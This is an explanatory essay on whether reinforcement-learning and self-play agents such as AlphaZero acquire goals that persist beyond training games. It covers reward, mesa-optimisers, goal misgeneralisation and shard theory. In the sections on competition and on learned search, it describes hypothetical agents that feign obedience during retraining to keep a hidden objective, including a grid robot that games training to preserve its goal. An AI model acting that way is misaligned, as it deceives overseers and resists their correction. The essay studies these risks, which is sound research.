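# Do agents trained only on game reward develop goals that outlast the game?

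## Self-play, game reward and three ways a goal could outlast a game

Self-play trains a game-playing program against current or past copies of itself. Arthur Samuel used a form of it for checkers in the 1950s. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that self-play has since led to play beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and several video games. In its purest form, the program begins with random moves, sees no human games and gets only the game's result as feedback.

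A program trained this way plays as if it were trying to win. Researchers disagree about whether anything inside it is trying to win in a sense that would matter outside the game. The question is partly practical, because developers now use reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes self-play, on systems that do far more than play games.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and an environment responds. In a board game, the environment is mostly the opponent. The vocabulary below is standard, and *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) gives a textbook account of it.

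The policy is the trained function that turns what the agent observes into its next action. For each position *s*, it either picks one move or assigns a probability, written π(*a*|*s*), to every legal move *a*. Chess has far too many positions for a table with a row for each, so programmers use a neural network, a long computation whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The network has far fewer weights than there are positions, so it has to generalise. In a position that never came up in training, it computes a move from whatever regularities the weights encode. Much of the dispute about goals is over what those regularities are.

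The reward is the number the training process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. In chess it is commonly +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing for the moves in between. An episode is the stretch of play over which the training process counts reward. *GameSmith* (2026), a paper on self-play across synthesised games, uses the word in its usual sense of one play of a game from start to end. It can also mean the span of time whose results shape the agent's choices, which may differ from a single play. A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so that one side's gain is the other's loss.

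Each cycle of the loop starts with the policy playing a game against itself. The program records each position and the move the policy chose there. When the game ends, the program scores it according to the rules and labels each side's record +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

Then the training algorithm adjusts the weights. In the simplest scheme, a policy gradient, it makes every move from a won game slightly more probable and every move from a lost game slightly less probable. The size of the change depends on *R* − *b*, where *R* is the result and *b*, the baseline, is the expected result. In *GameSmith* the baseline differs between the two seats, since most games favour whoever moves first. The update is crude because it also strengthens blunders in won games, so good moves become more probable than bad ones only over a great many games.

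When the same policy plays both sides of a zero-sum game, the result averaged over the two seats is always exactly zero, which would leave nothing to improve. *GameSmith* handles this by treating each seat in turn as the learner and holding the opponent's copy fixed. Training therefore doesn't push the weights towards a White win or a Black win in general. If the weights encode an aim at all, it has to be something like "the side now choosing a move wins".

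Last, the opponent changes, and systems differ more in this step than in any other part of the loop. The obvious choice is the newest copy of the agent. Opponents then start weak and get stronger as the agent improves, and in the card game Big 2 this did slightly better than drawing opponents from saved earlier versions, according to *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026). But *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that an agent that only plays its latest self can cycle through strategies, learning to beat the current version while forgetting how to beat earlier ones, much as a rock-paper-scissors player might drift from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Many systems therefore mix the two kinds of opponent. In *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark built on a fighting game, the agent plays 80 per cent of its games against the current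 policy and the rest against stored snapshots, with a preference for snapshots that are beating it.

Some systems described as "rewarded only for winning" were also rewarded for other things early in training. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* describes simulated robots that learned to sumo wrestle. At first they also earned reward for behavior such as standing up and staying near the middle of the ring, and the researchers gradually removed this extra reward until only the result counted. An agent trained this way might keep some attachment to standing in the middle, and it would be a mistake to attribute that to the competition.

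Most modern systems add a critic, a network that predicts future reward. Its output for a position, *V*(*s*), is the result to expect if play continues under the current policy. The critic makes learning faster because it can judge a move long before the game is over: if the predicted result jumps after a move, the move was probably good. A common way to train it is temporal-difference learning, which nudges each prediction towards the next one:

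*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *s*′ is the next position the agent faces, *r* the reward on the way there, α a small step size, and γ a discount on later reward, which is 1 for chess. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.2 for one position and 0.6 for the next, with no reward in between and α = 0.1. The first estimate rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.24. Over many games, these updates carry information about the final result back to the estimates for opening positions. The critic is the most obvious place to look for something that ranks outcomes inside a trained agent, although a network that predicts winning need not be what steers the agent towards it.

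### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the clearest example of the method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that takes a position and outputs a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the result, between −1 and +1. The same weights therefore serve as both policy and critic.

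The network does not choose the moves by itself. A tree search, which programmers wrote, looks ahead by playing out imagined continuations, 800 of them for each move in training. At every branching point it follows the move with the highest value of

*w*ₐ/*n*ₐ + *C* · *p*ₐ · √*n*/(1 + *n*ₐ)

which is the form Plaat gives for this family of programs. The first part is the average value of the continuations that began with move *a*. The second is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has hardly tried (*n*ₐ counts the tries of *a*, *n* those of all moves together, and *C* sets how adventurous the search is). Where a continuation reaches the end of the game, the search scores it by the rules; elsewhere it relies on *v*. It then plays moves in proportion to how often it explored them.

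After each game the training process compares the network's outputs with two targets. Writing *z* for the actual result and *q* for the proportions the search arrived at, it changes the weights θ so as to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σₐ *q*ₐ log *p*ₐ + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the estimate towards the true result, the second pulls the move probabilities towards the search's choices, and the third keeps the weights small. The reward *z* appears only in the first term, so the move probabilities have no direct target in wins and losses. They are trained to match a search that was guided by estimates of winning.

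AlphaZero always plays its newest weights against themselves, whereas its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, replaced its player only when a new version beat the old one by a margin of 55 per cent. AlphaZero started from random weights and trained at chess for nine hours, over 44 million games. The finished program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess engine.

Some of AlphaZero's tendency to play for a win therefore comes from its search, which people programmed to prefer moves with a high expected result. Explaining that preference doesn't require a theory of learned goals. It is harder to tell whether the network has learned a goal, and harder still with agents like OpenAI's wrestlers, where a network turns observations into movements with no programmed search on top.

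### What reward leaves behind

The result of a game affects AlphaZero's network only through the formula that changes its weights. The network does not receive the result as an input, so reward is not something it gets and enjoys. Its input for chess consists of the last eight positions and a few facts about the state of play, such as whose turn it is, the move count and who may still castle.

Training also stops. Plaat separates a training phase, in which the network learns, from a usage phase, in which the program only consults it. *Two notions of a goal* points out that once the weights are fixed, an agent still chooses actions but no longer learns from their results. When AlphaZero plays a match, its search still scores checkmates in the lines it searches, but no reward afterwards changes its weights. Some systems keep learning in use, as people do, so the separation doesn't apply to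 them.

So a finished agent cannot be playing for reward in the simple sense of working to get its next reward. If it has an aim, training left that aim in its weights, and it need not be an aim for reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, offers a test. A "reward optimizer" reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Such a chess agent would rather have a win logged without playing a game than deliver a checkmate that nobody records. An agent that is not a reward optimizer could still have a strong aim of delivering checkmate.

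Training could have left the agent with a learned objective, meaning something inside it that ranks outcomes and steers its actions towards the higher-ranked ones in many situations. Or it could have left only local behaviour, meaning responses that work in the situations met in training and that no ranking of outcomes steers. The two can look identical on the training games, and a difference would show, if at all, only when something changes.

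### Three senses of "outlast"

Persistence across situations means that the agent pursues the same aim when the rules, the map or the other players change. Suppose a chess agent plays a variant where the first pawn to reach the far side wins and checkmate counts for nothing. If it still tries to checkmate the enemy king, and finds new ways to do so when the familiar attacks no longer work, its aim has persisted. The new attacks matter because an agent with only habits would also make some moves against the king. Skill can carry over without telling us much about aims. OpenAI's wrestling agents stayed upright in a simulated wind they had never met, which shows that they had good balance but not what goal they were pursuing.

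Persistence through training means that the agent still pursues an aim from one game after training on another task. Suppose the developers train the chess network further on a version where a player wins by losing all their pieces. If it then tries for checkmate in positions that neither kind of training covered, the old aim has persisted. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a similar effect in small maze-running agents, whose preferences for objects from a first training stage partly remained after a second, though those agents had no opponents.

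Persistence past the end means that the agent acts to affect what happens after the game that earns the reward. A chess agent whose training counted each game separately would show this if it deliberately lost from a winning position so that its opponent would trust the same bad opening tomorrow, because nothing in today's result could justify losing.

An agent could have any one of these without the others. It might seek checkmate on every board anyone devised, but lose that aim after a day of training on another game and have no tendency to affect anything after the final move. Or the aim might survive months of other training but stay tied to the ordinary board, so that the agent moves pieces aimlessly on a slightly different one. An agent that deliberately loses today's game to help it win tomorrow's might do so only in standard chess, and might stop after a little retraining. Evidence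 for one kind of persistence is therefore weak evidence for the others, though it may still be some evidence. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, group long timeframes, wide ranges of tasks and unprecedented situations together under "broadly-scoped goals", and suggest that a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent than one with a time limit or a list of exceptions. If they are right, the kinds of persistence would tend to occur together.

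An agent can go wrong in two ways when its situation changes. In a capability failure, it stops behaving competently towards any goal. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but uses them for something other than the intended goal. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the video game CoinRun that ran skilfully past the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, adds the condition that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal. The agent instead pursues a proxy goal, an aim that went together with reward in training but may not do so elsewhere. In chess, winning material could be a proxy goal because it usually goes with winning the game.

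People who expect lasting aims think that competition, especially across many varied games, favours agents with a general objective such as winning or gathering resources, and that agents will keep pursuing this objective in situations they never met in training. People who expect local behaviour think that reward only strengthens whatever computations produced good moves in the positions that came up, and that these computations need not amount to an aim. A third view treats a goal as a description that an observer uses to predict an agent, so the question is how far beyond the training games the description still predicts well.

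## The view that competition instils lasting aims

The case for lasting aims starts from the claim that an opponent keeps giving a learner new things to learn. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, describe a person alone at a 19-by-19 Go board who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the task becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years. Leibo and colleagues use the term autocurriculum for a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another, because every improvement by one changes what the others must do to succeed.

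Self-play creates such a sequence automatically. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* that self-play can produce behaviour far more complex than the environment.

Even when self-play doesn't cycle through the same strategies, agents abandon much of what they learn. Leibo and colleagues note that some chess openings AlphaZero favoured midway through training had vanished by the end. Someone who expects lasting aims can argue that training stops reinforcing a tactic suited to one generation of opponents once those opponents change. Only what helps against nearly all opponents is reinforced throughout training.

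### Motives that pay in almost every game

In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo based an argument about motives on autocurricula (challenges that agents create for one another). He considered large simulated worlds with many agents as a possible route to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the range of human mental skills). If the developers reward each agent for gathering virtual food, an agent might learn to predict the simulated physics, invent ways of communicating or form coalitions to get more than its rivals. The developers don't reward these skills directly, but the other agents make them worth learning. Ngo therefore expects most of the agents' behaviour to depend little on which reward the developers chose.

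Food may matter in one world and territory in another, but resources and allies help in nearly all of them, so Ngo thinks training reinforces a tendency to seek them almost regardless of the reward. He calls the resulting motives "core motivations". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued that an agent with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources as a means to it, and a theorem by Turner and colleagues makes a version of that argument precise. Bostrom's argument applies to an agent that already has goals, and Ngo distinguishes it from his own claim about how training gives an agent goals in the first place.

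The usefulness of resources alone doesn't explain why training should produce a lasting motive to gather them. An agent that works out afresh in each game that resources will help it win may gather just as many as one that wants them for their own sake. As long as resources always help, the two can't be distinguished by their reward.

Ngo also limits his argument by granting that agents trained to play Go and StarCraft very well don't seem to have very general cognitive skills. He takes this as a sign that a curriculum for general intelligence will be hard to design. AlphaZero has nobody to form a coalition with, and its only resources are things like pieces and space on the board. Finding no lasting aims in AlphaZero would therefore be only weak evidence against his argument, much weaker than finding none in agents trained in a rich world with many players.

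### The hoarder who becomes a chief executive

Ngo imagines an agent that has come out of long training in such a world with a motive to amass resources. Its developers want it to run a company without hoarding anything for itself, so they train it a little further on the work of a chief executive. The agent might lose the old motive, or it might keep it and realise that the best way to amass resources in the long run is to feign obedience until it has more power. Either way, the developers see a good chief executive. Ngo thinks the pretence is more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas losing the motive means undoing something that training reinforced over a very long period.

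*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a small numerical example of the same reasoning. A robot on a three-by-three grid earns reward for going to corner A, but its learned objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training takes place only after the first two. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, training leaves its objective unchanged, and it can go to B in the other three. A robot that knows all this and has B as its objective will therefore go to A for as long as training lasts.

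For this to work, the robot must meet three conditions that Hubinger and colleagues list: its objective must extend across changes to its weights, it must have some model of what training is selecting for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. The chief executive must meet all three too. An agent that wanted only what it could gather in the current episode would gain nothing by waiting, so it would hoard at once and the retraining would penalise it.

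Counting inferences is also a doubtful way to predict what training will do. Training makes many small changes to the weights, each of which slightly improves reward given the current weights. If the agent hoards at first and sees the advantage of pretending only later, the early changes will already have weakened whatever made it hoard. Ngo's prediction is most plausible for an agent clever enough to pretend from the start. Once an agent pretends consistently, its real objective hardly affects its behaviour, so training does little to change it. Hubinger and colleagues describe such an objective as "crystallizing", meaning that it changes only through random drift and any general pressure towards simpler or faster networks.

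Ngo's remedy is to put human instructions into the simulated world earlier, during the long first phase, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. Many of the instructions would conflict with the agents' existing motives, so that obedience would predict reward better than hoarding did.

Commenters on the essay were doubtful. One imagined developers who tell agents to jump, select those that stay off the ground longest, and end up with agents that climb trees or leap off cliffs. Another applied the chief executive example to the remedy, arguing that agents that had already learned to preserve themselves and acquire resources could infer that obedience serves those ends. Hubinger (2020) makes the same objection in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* and adds that the agents might learn to cooperate with each other but not with people.

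Ngo agreed that the concern was real, but replied that retraining as a chief executive might start 99 per cent of the way through training, whereas obedience training might start 20 per cent of the way through. He added that instructions can push directly against the motives an agent already has, which is much harder to arrange in a chief executive's job. His percentages are only illustrations, but the reply weakens the original claim. If well-aimed training can remove a motive at the 20 per cent mark, motives last only when later training is too short or too indirect to remove them.

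### A learned search with its own objective

All of this assumes that training produces motives, and Hubinger and colleagues give a reason why it might. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies to find those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that does such a search itself, and its mesa-objective is the objective that guides the search. This is a strict kind of learned objective, because the network must also have learned to search. AlphaZero's tree search doesn't qualify because programmers wrote it by hand.

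Why would training build a search that nobody asked for? It can either prepare good responses in advance or build a network that works them out as situations arise. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a simple model. There are *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Training can do a total amount of selection *P*, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. The agent's own search contributes *x* bits in each situation, and building a search that strong costs training *f*(*x*) bits. Training has to divide what is left among all the situations, but the search works at full strength in every one. The best choice of *x* is the one that maximises

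(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

As an invented example, let *P* be 1,000 and let a 10-bit search use 400 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, an agent without search gets 1,000/10 = 100 bits in each, and an agent with search gets 600/10 + 10 = 70. With 100 kinds, they get 10 and 16. The agent with search gets more once there are more than 40 kinds, which is why people who expect lasting aims care so much about varied training.

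Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that nothing learned for one situation helps in another. Real networks reuse much of what they learn across situations. A chess network that has learned to keep its king safe can apply that habit in new positions without searching. The more widely such habits apply, the less a network gains from search.

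A bias towards simple networks also favours search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than every turn through one long maze. Large networks have more room for a search, and memory lets them store intermediate results. Having to predict people might also help, since a network that can model someone else's planning could use the same machinery to plan for itself. But some tasks don't need search, such as tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly with a few rules. A penalty on computing time favours ready-made responses, and if programmers supply a search, the network has less to learn. Training also has to reach the search through small improvements, which is a problem if half a search algorithm is useless.

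By these standards, AlphaZero's network is a poor candidate for a mesa-optimiser. But Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Writing in 2019, they offered no experiments and expected mesa-optimisers mainly in more advanced systems than existed then.

### Why the objective may differ from the reward

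Even if training does produce a search, it has no direct control over what the search is for. Training picks the weights θ whose behaviour earns the most reward, and the network picks the behaviour π that does best by its own objective:

θ\* = argmax_θ E[*O*_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[*O*_mesa(π | θ)]

Here *O*_base is the reward, *O*_mesa is the network's objective, and E is the expected value. *O*_mesa affects the reward only through the agent's behaviour, so any objective that produces the same behaviour in training does equally well. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things earn the same reward, but their rewards would differ if the doors were blue.

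Hubinger and colleagues also think training may favour proxy goals because they require less reasoning. A child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing its toe without first working out that the injury would slightly lower its chance of reproducing twenty years later, as it would have to if it cared only about spreading its genes. This helps to fill the gap in Ngo's argument, because an agent that wants resources for their own sake doesn't have to rediscover in every game that they are useful. A proxy may also be simpler to represent, and the agent may learn it first, since knowing how a proxy leads to reward is no use until the agent can obtain the proxy.

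Chess fits this argument only partly. Hubinger and colleagues expect the true objective to be especially hard to represent when an agent's inputs contain little information about it. Checkmate can be read directly from the board, but it is usually too many moves away to calculate, and material is an easily computed guide until then. A chess network might well learn to aim at both checkmate and material.

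Ngo and colleagues think it is hard to specify what would count as an explicit objective inside a network, so they use a looser definition. A policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with learned models of the current state, the results of each action, and reward. It generates many sequences of actions, predicts their results, and refines its plan towards those with the most predicted reward. A single network without these separate parts could do the same implicitly. On a strict reading of "consistently", the agent must pursue the outcome even when it isn't useful for anything else, so resources would not count as a goal for an agent that wants them only in order to win.

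Ngo and colleagues expect policies to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. In a single maze game, many features may correlate with reward by accident. Training on many different tasks removes most of these accidental correlations, but resources remain useful across tasks. Varied training is a natural remedy for proxy goals, but if Ngo and colleagues are right, it would leave the most widely applicable ones in place.

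Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), in *What goals will AIs have?*, apply similar reasoning to an imagined AI system of about 2027, trained by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. It might come to want resources or knowledge for their own sake. If it had played thousands of computer games early on, it might even want score counters to go up, and a counter added to its office messaging software would then distract it from its work. They also see reason for doubt, because such goals are rather specific compared with all the other proxies a network could learn. Three of the authors put the chance that proxy goals of some kind would feature prominently at 50, 50 and 80 per cent, and said they were extremely uncertain.

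### The analogy with human evolution

All these arguments for lasting aims draw on human evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people want such things as food, company and status, and some decide not to have children. They still want these things in surroundings nothing like the ones they evolved in. Ngo and colleagues add that people evolved to seek the approval of those around them and now seek it from strangers across the world, or from later generations. Ngo also points out that the old drives survive the few years of learning that can prepare someone for a modern job.

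This shows that a selection process can produce lasting aims that differ from what it selects for. It is much weaker evidence of how often that happens. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call the analogy evocative and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. They note that most organisms, such as plants, aren't trying to achieve anything and only follow heuristics that evolution selected. Plants also compete, so competition alone is not enough to produce lasting aims.

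Evolution also works differently from training. It selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this bottleneck favours compact solutions such as a general search. Training has no such bottleneck because it sets each weight directly. Early humans had no way of learning that genes existed, so they could hardly have aimed at spreading them, whereas a game-playing agent can often observe what counts as winning. The comparison is weakest for retraining, which can change the weights that hold an agent's old aim, while going to school doesn't rewrite the genes behind a person's drives.

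### What the view predicts

The view makes a fairly definite prediction about persistence across situations. Agents trained on varied games with many players should keep collecting resources and seeking allies in a new game where neither helps them win, and should find new ways to do so when the old ones fail. An agent that valued resources only as a means would stop once it could tell they were useless. The effect should grow with the variety of the training games, and should be much weaker in an agent that has played only chess.

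An aim should survive later training if it formed early, if many games reinforced it, and if the later training is short or rarely conflicts with it. Long training that directly opposes the aim should wear it down, unless the agent can hide it. The single-player maze-runners in Brown and Young's study fit this prediction.

The claim that goals persist past the end of the game has the least support. When training scores every game separately, competition gives an agent no reason to care about the next one. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would encourage objectives that extend across changes to the weights. They think such objectives are most likely when the training set-up calls for them, for instance because actions in one episode permanently affect later ones. Without such a set-up, the view has to rely on the suggestion by Ngo and colleagues that a goal without a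 time limit may be simpler to represent. The chief executive example depends on this persistence, since an agent has no reason to feign obedience during retraining unless it cares about what happens afterwards.

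## The view that game training produces only local behaviour

People who expect only local behaviour think that many policy-gradient updates can produce a very strong player without producing anything that aims at winning.

### One win and one loss

Consider a chess policy so small that it has a single weight, *w*. A detector *f* outputs 1 when the enemy king is exposed and 0 when it is safe. The policy attacks with probability

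*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*wf*))

and otherwise makes a quiet move. After a game in which it attacked, the policy-gradient update is

*w* ← *w* + α(*R* − *b*)(1 − *p*)*f*

where *R* is the result, *b* the baseline and α the step size. Let *w* start at 0, so that *p* is 0.5, and take α = 1 and *b* = 0. The policy attacks an exposed king and wins. The weight rises by 0.5, and the probability of attacking an exposed king rises to 0.62. In the next game the policy attacks an exposed king and loses. The weight falls by 0.38, and the probability drops to 0.53.

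The result enters only as a number that scales the change. Training changes the link between exposed kings and attacks because that link was active when the policy chose its move. If the king had been safe, *f* would have been 0 and neither game would have changed anything. The finished policy contains no representation of winning. If someone changed the rules so that checkmate lost the game, the policy would keep attacking exposed kings until further training weakened the link.

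A large network could also contain one part that predicts who will win and another that uses that prediction to pick moves. The same update would strengthen both parts if they had contributed to the winning moves. So although reward can improve a policy that has no learned objective, the update rule doesn't rule one out.

### Turner's argument about reward

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* applies this reasoning to more capable agents. He suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds like something pleasant, with "cognition-updater". In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, and each press updates the robot's network. At those moments the network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the updates strengthen rules such as grabbing any trash in the centre of view. If the robot later learns what the button does, it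 has no evident reason to press it, because no earlier update strengthened a decision made for the sake of the button.

Turner thinks the robot would most directly come to aim at reward if it already made some decisions because they lead to reward, since updates could then strengthen that habit. He sees no more reason to expect such decisions early in training than to expect a robot in a blue room to clean for the sake of blue walls.

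One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward, as in the red doors example. Another objection relies on theorems that a learning algorithm eventually finds the best policy for its reward. Turner replies that the theorems hold only if the agent explores everything. By the objection's logic, people's own learning would force them to cross the world for a rewarding drug they had never tried. This reply is weaker for board games, where a terrible move loses only a game, though training still visits only a tiny share of all chess positions.

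In November 2022 Turner corrected the essay's claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, noting that this is not true in general. He now writes that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The one-weight policy shows why the difference matters, because the lost game made the quiet move more probable even though the policy hadn't played it. In September 2023 Turner added that the essay concerns model-free policy gradients, which train a policy without giving it a model to predict the consequences of its actions.

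Turner's argument is about reward and doesn't rule out other aims. He expects an intelligent robot's trash-related computations to work in a broad range of situations and steer it towards a future with the trash put away. Such a robot would avoid pressing the reward button because doing so would train it to care about something else. The robot would therefore have a learned objective that it protects from further training. Someone who expects only local behaviour has to go further than Turner and argue that training doesn't produce even this kind of aim.

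### Screwdrivers and appetites

In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) discussed an older form of the idea from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who held that an organism carries out its inherited adaptations rather than trying to maximise its reproductive success. Human taste buds still respond to sugar and fat as they did 50,000 years ago, when both were scarce, even though many people now have too much of them. Taste buds exist because a long line of ancestors liked sugar and had children. But a taste bud is only a sensor connected to circuits that make a person want similar food, and nothing in it refers to having children.

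Yudkowsky compares an evolved adaptation to a screwdriver. Someone designed the screwdriver for a purpose, but a Phillips screwdriver doesn't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. Past wins shaped a chess network much as ancestors' reproduction shaped the adaptation. Those wins explain why the network attacks exposed kings, so an observer who says it attacks "in order to win" may be describing its history rather than how it works.

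The comparison also gives the opposing view some support. Taste buds work by making people want things, and people make elaborate plans to get chocolate, which no hunter-gatherer ever ate. An organism that executes adaptations can therefore have lasting desires. The distinction gives a reason to doubt that a trained network aims at reward, or even at winning, but it doesn't settle whether the habits it learned in training include lasting desires.

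### Many drives instead of one aim

Shard theory, which Turner and the researcher Quintin Pope developed in 2022, proposes that reinforcement builds many separate drives, or shards, that resemble appetites. Each becomes active in situations like those that built it and pushes the agent towards certain outcomes. A chess network might have one drive towards trapping the king and another towards keeping its pawns connected, and the position would determine how much each affects the move.

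An agent with a single objective ranks outcomes by the same standard everywhere, whereas a drive's influence depends on the situation. A drive is also more than a reflex, which is a fixed response to a fixed stimulus, like that of the one-weight chess policy. An agent with a drive towards cheese would go left in one maze and right in another, depending on which way leads to the cheese. Shard theory is therefore a moderate form of the local view, in which each drive ranks outcomes but only over a limited range of situations.

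Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that seems to have such drives. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues tried to predict which it would reach in about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split at a fork. Guessing the cheese every time was right 71.4 per cent of the time, while a statistical model that used only three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. These were the distance from the corner to the cheese, the distance from the fork to the cheese through the maze, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

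The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. This fits a drive that nearby cheese activates, which is how Mini and colleagues interpret it. An agent with a single objective that gave some value to both places could also choose between them, but it should do so by weighing their value against how far it has to walk.

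They also found part of the drive inside the network. Of 128 channels (grids of numbers) about halfway through, 11 tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that other maze, the agent's most probable move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Setting one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels to a high value often made the agent go to a spot the researchers chose.

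A simple reflex would not lead the agent to a new target like this. But the control was only partial, and the agent ignored some targets, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. The agent also trained alone in its mazes, so the experiment shows that reward training can produce context-dependent drives, but not that self-play usually does.

### When habits are cheaper than a goal

Which of these things a network learns depends partly on how much each costs to store. Suppose good play needs *n* separate rules of *r* bits each, while a planner takes *s* bits and a goal for it takes *g*. Habits are then cheaper if

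*n* × *r* < *s* + *g*

Tic-tac-toe clearly meets this condition. Whether chess does depends on how many exceptions its rules need, not on how many positions it has, because *n* counts rules, and a rule such as "recapture a lost piece" covers a vast number of positions. Hubinger and colleagues think that Go, chess and shogi favour search because one strategy, looking ahead with the help of rules of thumb, performs well in every position. At the other extreme, if the right answers followed no pattern, a general method would have nothing to exploit.

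The computation needed to run an agent favours habits, since a planner has to do its work again at every move. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that developers of many models used far more computation to train them than to run them. In that case, it is generally more efficient to do the work during training and end up with a network of finely tuned heuristics.

Training on varied tasks makes purely local behaviour less likely, as in the previous section's model of search. *Physics of RL* (2026) presents a different toy model, in which an agent can succeed at a task either by reasoning about what earns reward or by using skills specific to that task. Each approach becomes more common when it succeeds. It also improves with use, and some of that improvement carries over to similar tasks. With one task, reasoning about reward becomes dominant if it starts out more effective and the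 local skill improves slowly, or if it starts out less effective but improves fast enough to catch up. With more tasks, it can become dominant even if it was very rare at first, though the rarer it was, the more varied the tasks have to be.

This result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. A commenter objected that if such reasoning helps only an agent that already has the local skill, training might do better to improve that skill. The essay calls the assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them.

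The same analysis could apply to any habit of thought that helps across many tasks, including working out what wins under the current rules. An agent that plays only chess benefits little from that habit, because the rules never change. The local view is therefore more plausible for single-game agents like AlphaZero's network than for an agent that has played thousands of different games.

### Gwern's objection

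The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects that planning systems, among which he includes AlphaZero, do optimise for reward. If AlphaZero's search ran long enough to follow every line to the end of the game, the true results would correct any errors in the network's estimates, such as overvaluing captured pieces. Gwern therefore regards the network as a store of shortcuts for the search. He adds that Go programs with this kind of search would give up territory when ahead to make the win safer, because their reward depended only on winning, not on the margin.

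Turner agrees that a system optimises for reward if most of its planning power comes from a search that scores outcomes directly by reward. But AlphaZero's search relies mostly on the network's learned estimates. He therefore thinks AlphaZero may be pursuing something that correlated with reward in training, which could be winning, capturing pieces or "something stranger".

Part of this dispute is about what "reward" means. AlphaZero's search considers only moves on the board, so it never has to choose between winning and merely having a win recorded. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer depends on that choice. Gwern's Go example shows that a whole program can steer towards winning, even when that means sacrificing a proxy for winning. This refutes the claim that game-playing systems never have objectives, but not the narrower claim about trained networks, because programmers wrote the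 search.

Gwern's other argument, in the 2024 discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, does not depend on a programmed search. A hypothetical network must choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to choose left, and it keeps choosing left if the levers are swapped after training stops. A recurrent network, which has a memory, is trained by the same method but also receives the record of its past rewards. After a swap, it chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, although its weights are frozen. Gwern's explanation is that it has learned to estimate the chance of a swap and to choose whichever lever has the higher expected reward. If this is right, a model-free training method would have produced an agent that uses a model.

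The example shows that the training method alone doesn't determine what kind of agent results. It is weaker evidence of a lasting aim, because the network must have met swaps in training to have learned to expect them, so a swap isn't a new kind of situation for it. Gwern also notes that once the network has solved the problem, a one-line rule that changes levers according to recent rewards could replace it. Planning takes a lot of computation, he says, and it often makes sense to turn a planner's solutions into heuristics that take little.

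AlphaZero's training similarly teaches the network to predict which moves the search will choose. The network can learn which moves planning produces without learning to plan itself, although researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside a chess network.

### Predictions and possible refutations

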